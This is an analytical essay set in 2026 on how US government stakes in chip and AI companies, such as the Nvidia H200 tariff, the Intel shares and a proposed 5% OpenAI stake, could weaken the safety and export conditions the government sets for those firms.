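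- shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use;
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening requirements;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.

A 25% tariff applied to chips that entered the United States on their way to China. A Taiwanese company makes the H200, and chips bound for China have to pass through the United States for testing, so the government can tax them on arrival. An import tariff also presumably helps avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

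This design ties the revenue to a security condition. If the Bureau waived the American test, Nvidia could ship the chips straight from Taiwan to China and the government would lose the tariff. The cap on quantity, by contrast, limits revenue, so an official who cared only about revenue would keep the test and raise the cap.

The administration gave commercial and strategic reasons for the change. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary for export controls, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem and that controls should keep up with technology while protecting national security. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said selling advanced chips to China discourages Chinese companies from working harder to catch up with Nvidia and AMD, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Nvidia δεν έχει πωλήσει ακόμα τα τσιπ N200 στην Κίνα*. Lawmakers and former officials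 of both parties objected, and opponents feared that buyers could divert the chips to military use.

Sacks's argument is hard to test, but China's behaviour fits part of it. Beijing held back approval for the H200 to favour domestic chips, as one would expect if American imports threatened China's own chip industry. As a result, however, permission from Washington did little to slow Chinese competitors.

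### Sales and receipts up to late 2026

Nvidia sold very few H200 chips to Chinese customers for most of the year. A Commerce official told Congress in February 2026 that, as far as he knew, it had sold none. In May the company still reported no revenue from these sales, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*. Washington had licensed some sales by then, and it eventually approved ten Chinese buyers.

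In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. If the tariff applied to all of them at their full selling price, it would have raised $600 million. The actual amount could be lower, because importers may declare a lower value. It could also be higher, because the tariff is due when chips enter the United States, not when a customer pays for them. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, and some or all of them may already have incurred the tariff.

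On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* connects the halt with Beijing's import limits. Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* reports that Kress also told CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 anywhere. The company may therefore have been retiring an old product.

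If the US government had set its export policy to raise revenue, it would have behaved differently in 2026. Nvidia asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China, which would probably have brought in far more than the H200, but the administration never agreed. The day before Kress's announcement, the administration increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and limited sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

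This is decent evidence that the revenue share did not control the policy, but it is not a strong test, because Beijing blocked most of the sales and Washington never had a large, steady income to protect. The administration might have found it harder to tighten the rules if the tariff had been raising several billion dollars a year.

### Trading a condition away and letting it erode

A government's financial interest in a company can undermine the conditions it sets in two ways. The government can trade a condition away to obtain a stake, as the US did with Intel's grant terms. A condition can also erode once the government holds a stake, if it gradually stops enforcing the condition because enforcement would lower the stake's value. This happened with the pay limits at GM and Ally.

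The Intel amendment took effect only once Commerce had received the first shares and the warrant, and it describes the changes as "partial consideration" for them. Commerce owned no Intel shares beforehand, so it cannot have dropped the public-interest terms to protect the value of a holding. The deal shows that officials may give up such terms to acquire a stake, but it is not evidence that owning one makes them lenient.

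The Nvidia case fits neither description well. The administration decided to relax the H20 restriction before it asked for money. It announced the H200 permission and the 25% together, so the order of events cannot show whether one caused the other. Any erosion would have had to come later, but the policy became stricter.

When Commerce gave up its share of Intel's profits in exchange for stock, taxpayers bore the loss and also received the compensation. If it had traded away a safety test instead, the government would still have received the stock, but the loss would have fallen on the people the test protected, who would have had no part in the negotiation. Officials could make such a trade look like a good bargain by counting only what the government received.

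A trade is at least easier to see and prevent than erosion, because it happens on one date and in one document. Anyone negotiating an Intel-style stake in an AI developer could make such a trade before the government owned any shares. Erosion happens through many small decisions, so stopping it requires someone to keep watching after the deal.

Export controls on Intel's chips could still erode, because the Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and its Bureau of Industry and Security also decides which chips Intel may export. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it warned investors about the government's additional powers over the laws and regulations that affect the company. The AIG trust kept the roles of shareholder and regulator apart. Luther Lie, a corporate lawyer, argues in *How the Return of the Shareholder State Affects Corporate Governance*,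 on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that state ownership succeeds only when these roles are separate.

One could look for erosion by checking whether Intel gets export licences more easily than its competitors. AMD is the obvious comparison, but the government has also sought a share of the revenue from AMD's sales to China.

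## The proposed US government stake in OpenAI, 2026

The Commerce Department could end up as both a shareholder and a regulator of OpenAI, as it is with Intel. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, while Commerce staff tested it. On July 2, with most customers still waiting for the model, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had talked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about both the model and the shares.

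OpenAI had not failed and wanted no money in return, so the proposed stake was a possible gift rather than a rescue. Even so, no other AI case comes closer to the conflict between repayment and safety.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for the delay. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure models this powerful had adequate safeguards.

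OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a limited preview. About 20 partners got access, and Altman told staff that the government was approving it "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Altman accepted the testing, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes him as saying that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

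| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order on voluntary testing of new models |
| June 5 | Trump says his team will look into a public stake in AI companies |
| June 12 | Commerce restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for a few partners only |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts its restrictions on Anthropic |
| July 2 | The Financial Times reports the talks about a 5% stake |
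| July 7 | OpenAI announces the public launch |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 goes on general release |

The request had no clear legal force. Trump's order created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official points out that the same order bars mandatory licensing of AI models. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, objecting to reports that the administration had given OpenAI its approval.

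Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval from government agencies (Tom's Hardware). Two weeks before the preview, the department he leads had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own step as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, but OpenAI had reason not to refuse a request after seeing a competitor lose its best products.

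An informal hold of this kind is also easy to weaken without leaving a record, because a government that wanted to be lenient with OpenAI could choose not to ask for one next time.

Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. The general release followed 13 days after the preview, about as soon as Altman had hoped. He said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If some of those changes improved the safeguards, the hold worked as a safety condition should, even though no law required it. But Altman could equally have meant changes to the timetable or the choice of customers.

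### The offer of shares

Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer put 5% of its shares into a public fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state started with oil revenue and which pays residents a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion, based on its March valuation of $852 billion. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same 5% would be worth $62.5 billion.

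The talks were at an early stage. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with them, and Reuters, in a report carried by CTV News, could not immediately verify the story. Altman had spoken to Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a public fund to own half of the big AI companies. None of OpenAI's competitors had said it would take part.

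Altman had first pitched a government stake in early 2025, more than a year before GPT-5.6, and Trump had talked publicly about the idea three weeks before the model was delayed. This history weakens any suspicion, based on the timing, that OpenAI offered shares to get the model released. Anthropic is a rough comparison. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake. Commerce still lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days, while OpenAI waited 13 days under a milder restriction. Two cases are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that talking about shares got OpenAI a quicker release.

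Trump was still noncommittal in the autumn. In an interview that TIME published on October 1, he ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." By late November, attention had moved to Nvidia. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* quotes Trump as saying it was "probably not too late" for a stake in the chipmaker, and mentions a 5% stake in OpenAI only as something Altman had discussed in July.

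The administration would probably need an act of Congress to take the shares. It acquired its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, which does not obviously cover a software company. But it has acted without a clear legal basis before. Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* argues that the White House began buying stakes one at a time after realising that a national investment fund would require legislation. Cato, which opposes the policy, counts 41 companies, although 22 of those deals had only been announced.

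The midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress from 2027. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that Democrats will "definitely" examine the government's stakes in private businesses (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Some Democrats already complain that nothing stops these shareholdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions, and critics have the same worry about OpenAI.

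### Would a shareholder hold back fewer models?

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* observed that if the government accepted the shares, it would have a "vested interest" when deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release. DeHaven compares a government in that position to a referee with a stake in the teams.

According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the banking committee, argues that a government with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to rescue the company if it got into trouble, and to go easy on safety regulation in the meantime. She had written to White House officials in November 2025 to demand assurances that there would be no bailout. Her letter accused companies of a familiar strategy: "take on enough debt, make enough risky bets, and then demand a taxpayer bailout".

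Some industry observers also expected a stake to soften regulation, though nobody has tested these opinions. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought a stake agreed before OpenAI's stock-market listing could ease investors' worries about American regulation. Investors would have little reason to feel relieved unless they expected the government to treat a company it partly owned more gently. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation.

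The financial loss from a single delay is too small to explain much leniency. Under the assumptions in the earlier three-month example, a 13-day hold would cost a developer of OpenAI's size about $250 million in revenue. A 5% shareholder's portion would be $12.5 million, or 0.03% of a stake worth $42.6 billion. Changes in Intel's share price on an ordinary morning affect the value of the government's portfolio by more than that.

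Routine testing would again cost far more than a single delay. If it cost 3% of the value of a firm worth $1.25 trillion, the government's share of the loss would be $1.9 billion. Warren's concern about safety regulation therefore applies better to a lasting rule than to a delay like the one in June.

Her claim about a rescue is harder to support on financial grounds alone. By the time OpenAI needed a rescue, its shares would have lost most of their value, so a government with a 5% stake would have little financial reason to lend $100 billion to protect what was left of a $42.6 billion gift. It might do so for political reasons, particularly if it had put the shares into millions of household accounts and voters could see their balances falling.

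A stake in OpenAI alone would also give officials a reason to favour it over its competitors. If the government delayed an Anthropic model but let a similar OpenAI model through, Anthropic's customers would move to a company the government partly owned. Altman's plan for every developer to contribute would remove most of this temptation. If delaying a model cost OpenAI $10 billion in value and its competitors gained $6 billion of that, the government would lose $500 million with a 5% stake in OpenAI alone, but only $200 million with 5% of every developer.

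However, such a fund would lose more than a stake in OpenAI alone from a safety rule that applied to every company. Anthropic listed its shares in late 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to UA.News' *Сінгапурський фонд GIC має намір зберегти інвестиції в ШІ-компанію Anthropic*. If a general testing rule lowered the value of both companies by 3%, a fund with 5% of each would lose $4.1 billion, more than twice its loss on OpenAI. The fund would lead the government to treat the companies more evenly but make it more reluctant to write rules for all of them. This seems a poor trade-off, because general rules matter more for safety than even treatment does.

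It would also be hard to tell whether a government stake had influenced a safety decision. Trump told TIME that he opposed AI regulation because it could put companies out of business, at a time when the government owned no shares in OpenAI. If he later accepted a stake and declined to delay a dangerous model, his critics would blame the stake, but he might have made the same decision without it.

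### The case for a stake

Supporters argue that the public should share in the money AI companies may earn while their products take people's jobs. In April 2026 OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) also reports the argument that taxpayers should get more than promises if these firms become some of the most valuable in history. Trump similarly described the idea as almost "a partnership with the American public" (*Trump says his team will ‘look into’ US taking stake*, The Straits Times).

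OpenAI's 5% alone would pay each American about $6 a year if it paid out at the same rate as the fund Sanders proposed. His office valued that fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. A $42.6 billion stake is 0.6% of the fund's value. Such a small payment weakens the case for the gift, but it also weakens one objection to it, since few voters would demand the release of an untested model to protect that income.

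The government could also raise the money by taxing AI companies. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, responded to the proposal with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Anthropic has suggested a dividend funded by taxes on the AI industry. Tax revenue also depends on profits, so the government would still have a financial interest in releasing models. But the gains and losses would be spread over years of budget figures, so officials would not see a loss within an hour of announcing a hold on a release.

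The danger at OpenAI lies in what the government does as a regulator. Supporters can point out that the government could hold its shares passively, as it does at Intel, but this would restrain it only as a shareholder. A delayed release would still lower the value of its shares.

Singapore shows that a state can own part of a frontier developer without much conflict. Its investment fund GIC held Anthropic shares worth about $15 billion at the listing price, roughly 1% of the company, and said it would keep them. Singapore does not decide when Anthropic may release a model in the United States, so its officials have little opportunity to protect the investment by relaxing a test. The US government could partly copy this arrangement by keeping its fund separate from the Commerce Department and giving the tests to an independent regulator. In July, the Commerce secretary was overseeing the testers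 and also discussing the proposed OpenAI stake.

A better argument for a stake is that a permanent owner has reasons to avoid disaster. A fund like Alaska's would have no planned sale date, so it could not pass a hidden fault on to a buyer. If it owned part of every developer, it would also lose money when an accident at one of them frightened customers away from the others. A short-term investor in a single company can ignore losses at the others. The argument fails for harm that doesn't lower the companies' share prices, such as thefts from thousands of small businesses.

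### How likely is a rescue?

After OpenAI's finance chief spoke of a federal "backstop" in November 2025, administration officials ruled one out. A year later, continuing to refuse looked harder because several companies that finance or build the AI industry's data centres were under strain.

The strain shows in the market for credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. DiMauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* in mid-October that investors were buying these swaps against heavily indebted companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the software and data-centre company Oracle. CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels the same week, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

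The premiums give a rough idea of what investors feared. If a lender loses 60 cents on the dollar in a default, a fair yearly premium is 0.6 times the chance of default that year. CoreWeave's premium of 13.14% would then mean a yearly chance of 21.9%, and a chance over five years of

1 − (1 − 0.219)⁵ = 71%.

The premiums below come from *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German investor site's summary of late-November market data. The last column uses the same calculation.

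| Company | Connection with AI | Yearly premium | Implied default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing power | 13.14% | 71% |
| SoftBank | Invests in OpenAI | 5.01% | 35% |
| Oracle | Builds data centres | 3.56% | 26% |
| Alphabet | Owns Google, a frontier developer | 0.94% | 8% |

These figures probably overstate the danger. Sellers of insurance charge for taking a risk as well as for the expected loss, and a few trades can move the price in such a small market. The site lists 68% for CoreWeave, with a warning that the figure is calculated from prices and is not a forecast.

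CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September and paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter. About $4.4 billion of its debt is due by the end of 2026 and another $6.2 billion in 2027, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. Oracle owed about $125 billion and planned to raise $20 billion more. In July, S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to the lowest grade above junk, according to Cabot Wealth's *What the Bond Market Is Telling Us About Leading AI Stocks*. A further cut would force many bond funds to sell Oracle's bonds.

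Frontier developers were in a better position. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In early November it raised only about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with perhaps $9 billion to follow, according to Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026). But a company that can still raise $11 billion does not need a rescue. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed. The cost of insuring the debt of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, reached a record in late November, according to Omni's *AI-oron driver upp priset på kreditskydd*, but SpaceX also has its rocket business to support it.

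The first AI rescue, if there is one, may therefore go to a company that owns data centres and trains no frontier models. Safety conditions would be awkward to apply to such a company. The government could require CoreWeave to rent computing power only to developers that test their models, but CoreWeave would then have to turn away customers while short of cash. As CoreWeave's lender, the government would also want developers to keep buying computing power, and a developer that has to shelve a model may buy less. The government would then have a financial reason to oppose release holds even at companies in which it had no stake.

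The government could reasonably refuse to rescue a bankrupt data-centre company, because the buildings and chips remain and creditors or a new owner can keep them running. The case for refusing is weaker if failures spread from one lender to the next, as they did in 2008.

Opponents of a bailout want politicians to commit in advance to refusing one. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, from the political action committee The People United, asks voters to get a public pledge from their representatives. A pledge is easy to make while no company needs a bailout, and a representative can break it in a crisis by saying that circumstances have changed. The White House also reportedly lobbied hard for Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang after its board dismissed him as chief executive, and Trump called him essential to keeping America's lead over China. An administration that intervenes over one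 executive would find it difficult to let a frontier developer close.

Section 1053 of the Senate's defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days to send congressional committees the unredacted terms of its past loans and share purchases. If the government does rescue an AI firm, it would help to require the same disclosure, so that Congress could see the safety conditions and any later letter that waived them.

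### A gift compared with a loan

The table applies the earlier formula to a gift and to a rescue loan, with the same 3% cost, $5 billion of prevented harm and full weight on repayment. In the last row, the developer's value has collapsed to $100 billion, and it owes $120 billion to the government, its only creditor.

| Government's claim | Value of the firm | Loss to the government | Office gives way if b is below |
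|---|---|---|---|
| 5% gift | $1.25 trillion | $1.88 billion | 0.38 |
| 50%, as Sanders proposes | $1.25 trillion | $18.75 billion | 3.75 |
| Loan of $120 billion | $100 billion | $3 billion | 0.60 |

A lender to a ruined developer therefore has more reason to drop the test than the owner of a 5% stake in a healthy developer worth more than twelve times as much.

The difference may be larger than the table implies. Treasury disliked selling GM shares at a loss, but a government that received its shares as a gift has no sum to recover, so it can't sell them at a loss. An official who expects no particular return may also give repayment less than full weight. If the official counted each dollar at half its value, the threshold for the gift would fall from 0.38 to 0.19.

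Trump's comments on Intel suggest treating this with some caution. The government put no new money into Intel either, yet he told TIME that the stake had made about "$60 billion", which was close to the whole holding's peak value. The holding later fell to roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Officials who have boasted of a $60 billion gain may feel they have lost $20 billion, and they could come to treat the old peak as their break-even price.

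A loan has one advantage for safety, because a lender dislikes gambles. Suppose the developer in the last row wants to release an untested model that has an even chance of raising the firm's value to $180 billion or reducing it to $40 billion. On average the firm would be worth $110 billion, $10 billion more than before. The shareholders would gain, since they would have an even chance of keeping $60 billion after the debt. The government would get either its full $120 billion or only $40 billion, an average of $80 billion, which is $20 billion less than it would get without the release.

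A government that had lent the money would therefore have a financial reason to forbid this release, while one that had received 5% of the shares would expect to gain $1.5 billion from it. The lender would have no such reason to forbid the release of a model that harmed outsiders but not the developer.
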